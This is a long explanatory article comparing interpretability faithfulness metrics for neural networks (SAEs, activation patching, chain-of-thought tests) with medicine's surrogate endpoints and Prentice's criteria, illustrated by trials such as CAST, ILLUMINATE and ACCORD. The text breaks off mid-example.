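# When an interpretability metric can stand in for faithfulness in larger models

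## What is faithfulness, and why is it measured by proxy?

Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, turn an input into an output through billions of arithmetic operations. A network learns the rules for these operations from data instead of having them written by hand, so the people who train it may have little idea how it arrives at a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain how. An explanation might list the words that mattered to an answer or diagram the parts of the network that produced it, but it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network does to produce its output.

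Researchers can rarely check directly whether an explanation of a large model is faithful. Instead, they compute an interpretability metric and treat a good score as evidence of faithfulness. Whether this is justified depends on how the metric and faithfulness are related, and medicine has long had a problem with the same structure.

The definition above follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but replaces their phrase "true reasoning process" with "what the model does", which leaves open whether a network's arithmetic counts as reasoning. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong on some input, and a strict yes-or-no test would fail practically every explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead defines a faithful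 explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

### Plausibility and accuracy are different properties

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a second program trained on human-written explanations can be attached to a model and generate fluent reasons for decisions it had no part in. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such reasons next to a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the reasons are unfaithful, the judge is worse off when they are more convincing.

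Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by having people grade explanations or by checking whether explanations help people do their jobs. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Their example is a made-up system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

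Predictive accuracy, meaning how well something predicts the world, is also distinct from faithfulness. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a simple linear formula to imitate the network. The formula captured 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. That was worse than both the network, which explained 87%, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data, which explained 78%. Even the 92% measures only agreement between outputs, which is weaker than faithfulness because two systems can reach the same outputs by different routes. Conversely, an explanation can be faithful when the model is wrong, by describing how the model reached the wrong answer.

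### Four kinds of explanation and their usual metrics

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. United States law obliges the bank to state its principal reasons, and an attribution might put missed payments and existing debt at the top of the list. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use this case and set out the common metrics, which work by deletion. Write s(x) for the model's score for its decision on input x, and R for the features that the explanation picks out:

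- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

If the model puts the probability of denial at 0.90, and removing the missed payments and the debt lowers it to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If those two features alone yield 0.80, sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

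Attributions cover only the input, while the other internal methods start from a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to an output. A single activation rarely has a single meaning, apparently because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when the researchers strengthened this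 feature, the model's replies began to dwell on the bridge.

SAEs have several metrics. Two are built into training, which minimises a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

where x is the original activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's version of it. The first term is reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, also describe "loss recovered", which measures how well the model still predicts text when x̂ takes the place of x inside it:

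loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and H₀ is its error when the activations are set to zero. If these errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the SAE recovers 95% of the performance lost by zeroing the activations.

None of these numbers shows what a feature means, so researchers use an automated interpretability score for that. One language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is how often it predicts correctly. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the score depends heavily on choices such as which passages researchers sample.

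A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a given behaviour. The basic tool for finding and testing circuits is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input to measure the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

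1. Choose two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
4. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

A component that moves the answer most of the way to "Paris" carries information about which landmark the prompt is about. The experiment doesn't test how the model handles English grammar, because both prompts have the same grammar.

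The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose the model shows the behaviour on one prompt (the clean one) but not on another (the corrupted one). Copying a component's clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying its corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour requires two components at once, restoring either alone does not bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If each component is a backup for the other, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one leaves the behaviour intact.

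Researchers score a whole circuit by patching everything outside it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) illustrates this with subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer singular verbs after "The book on the table" and plural verbs after "The books on the table". Suppose that in the full model, the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs rises from −0.6 to +0.6 when "books" becomes "book", a change of 1.2. Researchers then hold every connection outside the circuit at its value for "books", so that only the circuit can respond to the new word. If the difference now rises by 1.08, the circuit's score is 1.08 / 1.2 = 0.9. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full change in behaviour. Confusingly, the circuit literature calls this ratio "faithfulness", but it is one metric among others, and a circuit could in principle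 preserve the behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses.

The last kind of explanation is one the model writes itself. Language models often produce step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and it reads like an account of how they reached the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with rows of dots, then checking whether the answer changed. In one puzzle, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. The written steps affected this answer. When the researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model continued from the error and reached 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

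The metric is how often the answer changes under such edits. In the model Lanham and colleagues studied, now several generations old, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. An unchanged answer suggests that the answer was fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. If the answer does change, the reasoning may still be unfaithful, because it can influence the answer and still leave out much of what produced it. Lanham and colleagues therefore present each test as a way to rule out one type of failure. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) goes further and argues that tests based only on outputs measure self-consistency instead of faithfulness.

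### Why the truth is out of reach in a large model

Developers can record every activation in a neural network and rerun the model with any of them changed. But they have no list of the concepts that a large language model represents, or of the steps by which it combines them, so they can't directly check whether an explanation is correct. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through different proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

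The same gap makes it hard to check the proxies. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem for circuits. Validating a test of circuits requires showing that it can distinguish true circuits from false ones, and this takes models whose true circuits are already known. Nobody knows the true circuits of the models that people care about.

One way around this problem is to use a ground-truth model, which is a model or synthetic data source whose internal features or mechanism are known because its makers put them there. Gupta and colleagues made 86 small transformers (the type of network that underlies language models), nearly all of them from short programs with a known algorithm. A tool called Tracr can compile such a program into a transformer, but the result looks unnatural, with most of its weights at zero. The team therefore trained new networks to copy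 the compiled ones. During training, they patched matching parts of both networks and penalised any difference in the results. They also patched parts of the new network outside the intended circuit and penalised any effect on the output. The finished networks have known circuits and resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than the compiled ones do.

For features, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses no language model. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 invented features in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of a randomly selected set of features with random strengths. An SAE receives only the sum, but the researchers know the true features and can compare them with those the SAE finds.

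In both settings, researchers can measure faithfulness and check whether the usual metrics agree with it. However, the settings are less realistic, because each InterpBench model performs a single task and the synthetic activations are built to satisfy the assumption behind SAEs, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold in frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

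### Faithfulness as an endpoint

In medicine, the outcome that matters is called the true endpoint, and a measure used in its place is called a surrogate endpoint. Researchers use a surrogate when it is cheaper or faster to measure, or when the true endpoint can't be measured. Suppose a cardiologist wants to know whether a drug prevents deaths from heart disease. These deaths are infrequent and slow to come, so a trial that counts them needs many patients and several years. A blood test can show within weeks whether the drug lowers cholesterol, so cholesterol can serve as the surrogate. People with high cholesterol have more heart disease on average, but a drug that lowers cholesterol still may not save lives, because it may also affect the body in other ways.

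In these terms, faithfulness is a true endpoint, and metrics such as reconstruction error and the circuit ratio are surrogates. This parallel applies medical ideas to interpretability and is not an established result, since no published study appears to have tested faithfulness metrics against medicine's criteria for surrogates. The parallel is also imperfect, because a cardiologist can follow patients long enough to learn who died, but waiting does not reveal whether an explanation of a large model was faithful. This makes the problem harder in interpretability, where the closest equivalent to a completed follow-up comes from ground-truth models, which are small and artificial.

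Still, researchers face much the same decision as the cardiologist. When a new SAE reconstructs activations with less error, or a new search method finds circuits that score 0.95 where the old ones scored 0.90, they have to decide whether the better score means a more faithful explanation.

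## How have trusted surrogates failed in medicine?

Doctors have made this kind of decision many times, and later trials showed that some of those decisions were wrong. In each of the four failures below, a treatment improved a surrogate that specialists trusted. Investigators then ran a randomised trial, in which they assigned patients by chance to the treatment or a control group and counted deaths or fractures. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the treatment.

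### Irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, usually when the ventricles fall into a chaotic rhythm. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to prevent some of these deaths. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them well, but nobody had shown that either saved lives. A pilot study that began in 1982 enrolled 500 patients, too few to reveal an effect on mortality, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

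Every patient in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first took the drugs openly. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises clinical research, reports that investigators randomised only those whose irregular beats fell by at least 80%. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the number who passed as 1,727 of 2,309, or 75%. The surrogate, irregular beats, had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison, so a failure to suppress those beats could not explain the trial's result.

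After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

Most of the extra deaths were of the type the drugs were supposed to prevent. Arrhythmias killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other cardiac causes killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo, mostly patients who went into shock after a new heart attack or whose hearts were failing. Non-fatal problems, including new heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups. The usual explanation is that these drugs slow the electrical signal through heart muscle, which becomes dangerous when part of the muscle is short of blood. That would account for both kinds of death, but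 the trial didn't establish a mechanism.

### HDL cholesterol

People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles have more heart disease, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles have less, so HDL became known as "good cholesterol". A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others. In *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021) trace interest in blocking CETP to Japanese families whose CETP mutations gave them very high HDL and lower LDL. Blocking CETP also protected rabbits from clogged arteries. Population data, human genetics and animal experiments therefore all supported torcetrapib, the first CETP-blocking drug to reach a large trial.

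The trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with a statin (a standard LDL-lowering drug), and half took the statin with a placebo. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group, so both surrogates had improved substantially.

The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010), 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, compared with 5.0% of those on the statin alone. In the torcetrapib group, 49 patients died of cardiovascular causes and 40 of other causes, compared with 35 and 20 in the statin-only group. The overall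 death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, by 5.4 mmHg on average, and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. In an analysis after the trial, deaths were more common among patients whose blood pressure had risen little (1.5%) than among those whose pressure had risen more (0.9%), which is evidence against blood pressure as the cause. Deaths were also more common among patients whose potassium fell most or whose bicarbonate rose most, and aldosterone can cause both changes.

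There is good evidence that torcetrapib's side effects had nothing to do with CETP. Nurmohamed and Kastelein's review describes experiments in which the drug had the same effects in animals that lack CETP. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, looked for how the drug caused them, using blood samples from the trial. They started with 200 proteins whose levels had changed after three months on the drug, excluded those that cholesterol could have altered, and used inherited differences between people to estimate how the rest affect health. Seventeen proteins appeared to affect at least one disease or risk factor, and for four of these the predicted effect was higher blood pressure, as in the trial. These findings don't explain the deaths, but they show that the drug disturbed much more than cholesterol.

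If the drug's toxicity alone explained the failure, HDL might still be a good surrogate. Trials of later drugs tested this possibility.

- Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 30% and left LDL and blood pressure almost unchanged. In a trial of 15,871 patients, it had no effect on cardiovascular events over a median of 31 months (hazard ratio 1.04, where 1 means no difference in the rate of events).
- Evacetrapib nearly doubled HDL in early trials and also lowered LDL. Among 12,092 patients, 12.9% on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had an event, and the investigators stopped the trial after 26 months.
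- Anacetrapib more than doubled HDL in an earlier trial. In a study of 30,449 patients over about four years, 10.8% on the drug had a major coronary event, against 11.8% on placebo.

Anacetrapib, the one success, seems to have worked by lowering LDL. Nurmohamed and colleagues point out that its benefit was about what a statin would have produced by lowering LDL-type cholesterol by the same amount, so the huge rise in HDL isn't needed to explain it. They attribute evacetrapib's failure to a trial that was too short for lower LDL to benefit patients. Their review calls for some caution because it comes partly from NewAmsterdam Pharma, which is developing a newer CETP drug and promotes it for lowering LDL. But the case against HDL doesn't depend on their explanation of evacetrapib's failure. Dalcetrapib changed little besides HDL and did not help patients, and people who inherit gene variants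 that raise only HDL have no less heart disease than others.

### Bone density

Osteoporosis thins the bones, and people with thinner bones break them more often. Fluoride makes bone denser, and doctors used it to treat osteoporosis for decades before anyone ran a well-controlled trial that counted fractures.

In a four-year trial published in 1990, investigators randomised 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures to fluoride or placebo, and all of them took calcium. Relative to placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone, which are very large gains for an osteoporosis drug. Yet the fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures against 136 in the placebo group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Outside the spine, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24.

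Bone density probably failed as a surrogate for two reasons. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, but the bone's strength also depends on how the mineral is arranged, and bone formed under fluoride may be weaker. Fluoride also adds bone unevenly. Density rose most in the spine, which is largely spongy inner bone, but fell by about 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone. A scan of the spine alone would have missed that loss.

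In *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, an exchange of letters about the trial, Kanis, Mallette and colleagues objected that the trial's design may have exaggerated fluoride's risks and hidden some of its benefit. The pooled evidence supports part of this objection. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, combined the available trials and found that fractures outside the spine became more common as the dose rose, so a lower dose might well have done less harm. For judging the surrogate, though, the harm matters less than the finding that fluoride did not reduce spinal fractures overall, even though density had improved most in the spine.

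### Blood sugar

Glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, is the share of haemoglobin in the blood with sugar attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Hoogwerf (2008), in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, explains that doctors expected lower values to protect the heart because people with diabetes have two to five times the cardiovascular risk of people without it, and the risk climbs steadily with blood sugar, even within the normal range. Hoogwerf, an investigator in the ACCORD trial, also mentions an old doubt about whether high blood sugar causes heart disease or merely accompanies other causes, since it tends to occur together with obesity, high blood pressure and unhealthy cholesterol.

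ACCORD randomly assigned 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) report in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* that median HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 6.4% with intensive treatment and to 7.5% with standard treatment. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the investigators ended the intensive treatment. The difference was roughly one extra death a year for every 333 patients treated intensively.

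The main outcome combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It occurred in 352 patients with intensive treatment and 371 with standard treatment. Patients given intensive treatment had fewer non-fatal heart attacks (186 against 235) but more cardiovascular deaths (135 against 94). These differences largely cancelled out in the total, so the drug strategy appeared to have little effect either way.

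Nobody has a confirmed explanation. Hoogwerf considers dangerously low blood sugar, weight gain, the particular drugs and the stress of a demanding regimen as possible causes. Severe low blood sugar and large weight gains were more common in the intensive group, but when investigators examined each death, they found no significant link to low blood sugar. Analyses of weight and of individual drugs didn't account for the difference either, and nobody had measured stress.

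A later analysis, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, found that the extra deaths occurred only among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above about 7%. Within the intensive group, lower blood sugar was therefore still associated with survival, and a doctor comparing only those patients would have concluded that the treatment target was right. But the patients who reached the target may have been healthier to begin with. Only the comparison between the randomised groups avoids that problem, and it favoured standard treatment.

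It is uncertain how much of the harm was real. The difference in deaths was only just statistically significant, and two other trials of the time did not reproduce it. ADVANCE, with 11,140 patients, had slightly fewer deaths under intensive treatment, and a trial of 1,791 American veterans found no significant difference in cardiovascular deaths. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, which covers about nine years of follow-up of the ACCORD patients, reported no lasting effect on deaths overall, although cardiovascular deaths remained 20% more frequent in the intensively treated group. It is safer to conclude that large reductions in HbA1c in three trials failed to produce the fall in deaths that doctors had expected from the surrogate than to conclude that lowering blood sugar kills people.

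### A benefit that the surrogate missed

Surrogates can also make a good treatment look useless. In chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, white blood cells can't make enough superoxide, a chemical they use to kill bacteria and fungi, so patients suffer repeated, dangerous infections. Early laboratory work suggested that interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein, could raise superoxide production in some patients' cells, so superoxide was the natural surrogate.

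An international research group instead counted infections in a trial published in 1991, which randomised 128 patients to injections of interferon gamma or placebo for up to a year. Serious infections occurred in 14 of the 63 patients on interferon and 30 of the 65 on placebo. Including repeat infections, the interferon group had 20 and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly.

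The drug evidently worked through a mechanism that the superoxide test did not detect. A quicker and cheaper trial with superoxide as its endpoint would have found no benefit, and the researchers would have had good reason to abandon a treatment that prevented more than half of serious infections.

### A surrogate that worked

After surgeons remove a colon tumour, many patients receive chemotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells. In trials of this chemotherapy, the true endpoint is overall survival, the time until death from any cause. Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, can be measured sooner. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, list it among the successes of surrogate research in cancer.

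The evidence comes from a 2005 analysis by Sargent, Wieand and colleagues of individual records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomised trials. They compared each treatment's effect on disease-free survival with its effect on overall survival and found a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In 23 of 25 comparisons, the two endpoints would also have led to the same conclusion about whether a treatment made a significant difference.

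None of the four failed surrogates above had this kind of support when doctors began to rely on them. Specialists knew that patients with better values lived longer or broke fewer bones, but they had no series of trials showing that treatments improved the outcome in proportion to how much they improved the value.

Disease-free survival should also work in colon cancer because recurrence is the main way the disease kills after surgery, so a treatment that prevents recurrence has a short and well-understood path to saving lives. Among the patients in the analysis whose cancer returned within three years, 91% died within five years of entering their trial. Part of the agreement between the two endpoints is built in, because a death without recurrence counts as an event for both. This makes 0.92 somewhat less impressive than it would be for a blood test. But counting those deaths also means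 that a treatment with fatal side effects gets a worse score, whereas the cholesterol measurements could not reflect torcetrapib's harms.

Using a surrogate can give a trial its result years earlier. In a type of early breast cancer for which disease-free survival also performed well as a surrogate, Buyse and colleagues estimate that a fifth of patients relapse or die within about 6 years, but that it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

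### Sorting the failures by cause

Some treatments improved the surrogate but did harm by another route. Torcetrapib is the clearest case. It changed cholesterol as intended, but it also did harm that no cholesterol test could detect. Other drugs raised HDL at least as much without raising deaths, which is evidence that the harm came from torcetrapib itself and not from the change in HDL. CAST is probably another case, although its investigators could not confirm the mechanism. Measuring the surrogate more precisely would not have helped in either case. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists a direct effect that opposes the effect through the surrogate as one way a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome. By analogy, a change to how researchers train a sparse autoencoder could reduce its reconstruction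 error and, by a separate route, make its features a worse description of the model.

Some markers accompany an illness without causing it, because a third factor drives both. Changing such a marker doesn't help the patient, however well it predicted the illness. HDL appears to be such a marker for heart disease. The evidence came from dalcetrapib, which had few effects besides raising HDL. Torcetrapib could not have provided it, because the drug's toxicity would have hidden any modest benefit from raising HDL. The extra heartbeats in CAST may be another such marker. A badly scarred heart produces more of them and is also more likely to stop, so suppressing them may have left the danger in place. If so, the drugs had no benefit to offset their harm, but CAST can't separate the lack of benefit from the harm.

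**A marker can mislead when it captures only part of a treatment's effect.** Superoxide production missed most or all of interferon gamma's benefit to patients. Bone density made fluoride look better than it was. Density contributes to bone strength, but fluoride increased the quantity of bone at the apparent expense of its quality. Many interpretability metrics are also partial. For instance, a high "loss recovered" does not show whether a sparse autoencoder's individual features are the ones the model uses.

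ACCORD does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The extra cardiovascular deaths suggest that intensive treatment did harm by another route, but investigators looked for one and did not find it. The other two trials showed no clear benefit, which would fit blood sugar being only a by-product of the disease. But intensively treated patients in ACCORD had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, which suggests that blood sugar has some causal role.

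## Why is correlation not enough, and when does mediation suffice?

The four failed surrogates predicted which patients in a trial would do badly, but not how treatment would affect them. Statisticians call the first kind of prediction individual-level surrogacy.

They have also proposed several stricter tests that use data from a single trial. Below, T is the treatment (1 for treated patients, 0 for controls), S is the surrogate and Y is the true endpoint. In the invented examples, higher values of S and Y are better.

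### Prentice's criteria

To use S as a surrogate for Y, researchers test whether a treatment changes S and then draw a conclusion about Y. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines S as a surrogate for Y if a valid test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. This definition concerns only whether there is an effect, not its size.

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write out Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

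1. T affects Y.
2. T affects S.
3. S predicts Y.
4. Among patients with the same S, Y does not depend on T. In symbols, P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose S is blood pressure and Y is whether the patient avoids a heart attack. At any given blood pressure, patients on the drug must have the same risk of a heart attack as patients on placebo. If the drug also damaged the heart directly, patients on the drug would have a higher risk than placebo patients with the same blood pressure, and the condition would fail.

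Prentice gives an example in which the condition may be impossible to meet. Colleagues wanted an endpoint for breast cancer screening trials that could be measured sooner than death, and they considered a diagnosis of "advanced" cancer. The condition has to hold among women without that diagnosis, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out kill almost nobody. It also has to hold among women with the diagnosis, so the definition must be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancer are equally likely to die of it.

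Whether a measure meets the conditions also depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but it would be a poor one in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

Conditions 2 to 4 are not enough by themselves when S has more than two values. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with invented data on 1,000 patients, half of them treated.

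| Value of S | Control patients | Treated patients | Share with Y = 1, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 250 | 80% |

The treatment clearly changes S, S predicts Y, and treated patients do exactly as well as controls with the same S. Yet 280 of the 500 patients in each group have Y = 1, so the treatment has no effect on Y. It moves some patients from the middle category to the top and others to the bottom, and the gains and losses cancel out. Prentice knew this could happen but assumed it didn't, on the grounds that it would rarely matter. Checking condition 1 would also reveal this, but researchers can't do that in a new trial that measures only S.

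### Why the fourth condition is hard to establish

The first three conditions each require a relationship to exist, which enough data can show. The fourth requires that no relationship between T and Y remain after adjusting for S. Researchers test this by estimating the adjusted effect of T on Y. If it is clearly different from zero, they can reject the surrogate. If it isn't, the surrogate may be good or the trial may be too small to tell, so treating that result as a pass would favour surrogates from small trials.

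*Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) applies the test to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. In the placebo group, 168 men had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 130 in the drug group. The drug's effect, as a log odds ratio, was −0.26 (standard error 0.12), which is just statistically significant. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, the effect was −0.13 (standard error 0.13), which is not significant.

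The range of uncertainty around the adjusted estimate of −0.13 includes both zero and the original −0.26, so that estimate alone is consistent with cholesterol accounting for all of the benefit or none of it. A separate test of the drop from −0.26 to −0.13 showed that cholesterol accounted for at least part of the benefit.

A good surrogate can also fail the test because it is measured imprecisely. Cholesterol varies from day to day, so a single reading only approximates a man's usual level. Adjusting for that reading removes only part of the effect, even if cholesterol is responsible for all of it.

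Prentice thought that a case for the fourth condition would typically need biological arguments as well as data, and he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea. One reason was a large prevention trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol improved in the treated group without the expected reduction in heart disease deaths. Lowering blood pressure may take years to produce its full benefit and may never undo earlier damage. If so, a patient whose pressure has just fallen to 130 does not have the same risk as one whose pressure was always 130.

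### The proportion explained

Since nobody can prove that the adjusted effect is exactly zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect S accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of T on Y, adjusted for S) / (effect of T on Y, unadjusted)

The proportion is 1 if S captures the whole effect, because the adjusted effect is then zero, and 0 if adjusting for S changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for this proportion exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

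For cholestyramine, the proportion is 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about 0.50. The confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 5.91, which the paper calls too wide to be informative. It is so wide because the formula divides by the treatment effect, which the trial measured imprecisely.

As a rule of thumb, the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error, but even that may not be enough. Under conditions like those in the cholestyramine trial, a surrogate that explained the entire effect would have a 92% chance of passing the 0.5 threshold but only a 25% chance of passing 0.75. Buyse and Molenberghs also point out that researchers who already have such a clear effect on the true endpoint have little need for a surrogate.

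Buyse and Molenberghs use the example of a trial of interferon alfa in 190 patients with a disease that gradually destroys central vision. They asked whether vision loss at six months could replace vision loss at one year. The odds of vision loss at one year were about 19 times as high among patients who had lost vision at six months. But the proportion of the treatment effect explained by the earlier loss was only 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would still have run from 0.22 to 0.75. The very strong correlation across patients was therefore little help in determining how much of the treatment effect the surrogate captured.

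The proportion explained also depends on the scale. If adjustment reduces a log odds ratio from 2 to 1, the proportion explained is 0.5 on that scale but 0.73 on the excess odds scale. Freedman and colleagues concede that the choice of scale is often somewhat arbitrary.

More patients would narrow the interval, but they would not fix the more basic problem that the "proportion" can be negative or greater than 1.

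### A treatment that improves S and worsens Y

Suppose a treatment raises S by 2, and each unit of S raises Y by 1. The treatment also lowers Y by 3 through another route. The effect through S is the indirect effect, and the effect by any other route is the direct effect.

- indirect effect = 2 × 1 = 2
- direct effect = −3
- total effect = 2 − 3 = −1
- proportion explained = 1 − (−3)/(−1) = −2

The adjusted effect in the formula is the direct effect, because adjusting for S removes the part that goes through S. A share of −200% is meaningless. With a direct effect of −1 instead, the total effect would be +1 and the proportion explained would be 2, or 200%. With a direct effect of −2, the total would be zero and the proportion would be undefined. The measure behaves like a proportion only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, and researchers can't assume they do for a new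 drug.

The example is also a case of the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves S, and within each group, patients with higher S have higher Y, but the treatment makes Y worse. Researchers who measured only S would recommend the treatment. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets the standard definitions.

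Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, list three ways the paradox can arise. In one, the direct effect outweighs the indirect effect, as in the example above and probably in the torcetrapib trial.

Another is confounding, which means that S and Y share a cause. Suppose S is slightly harmful, so that each unit lowers Y by 0.5, while each unit of a patient's general health raises S by 1 and separately raises Y by 1.5. Healthier patients then have higher S and higher Y, and within each group Y rises by 1 for each unit of S, even though a treatment that raises S by 2 and does nothing else lowers Y by 1.

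The paradox can also arise when the treatment improves S in some people and changes Y in others. Imagine two equally common types of patient:

- In the first type, the treatment raises S by 3, but S has no effect on Y.
- In the second type, the treatment lowers S by 1, and each unit of S raises Y by 2.

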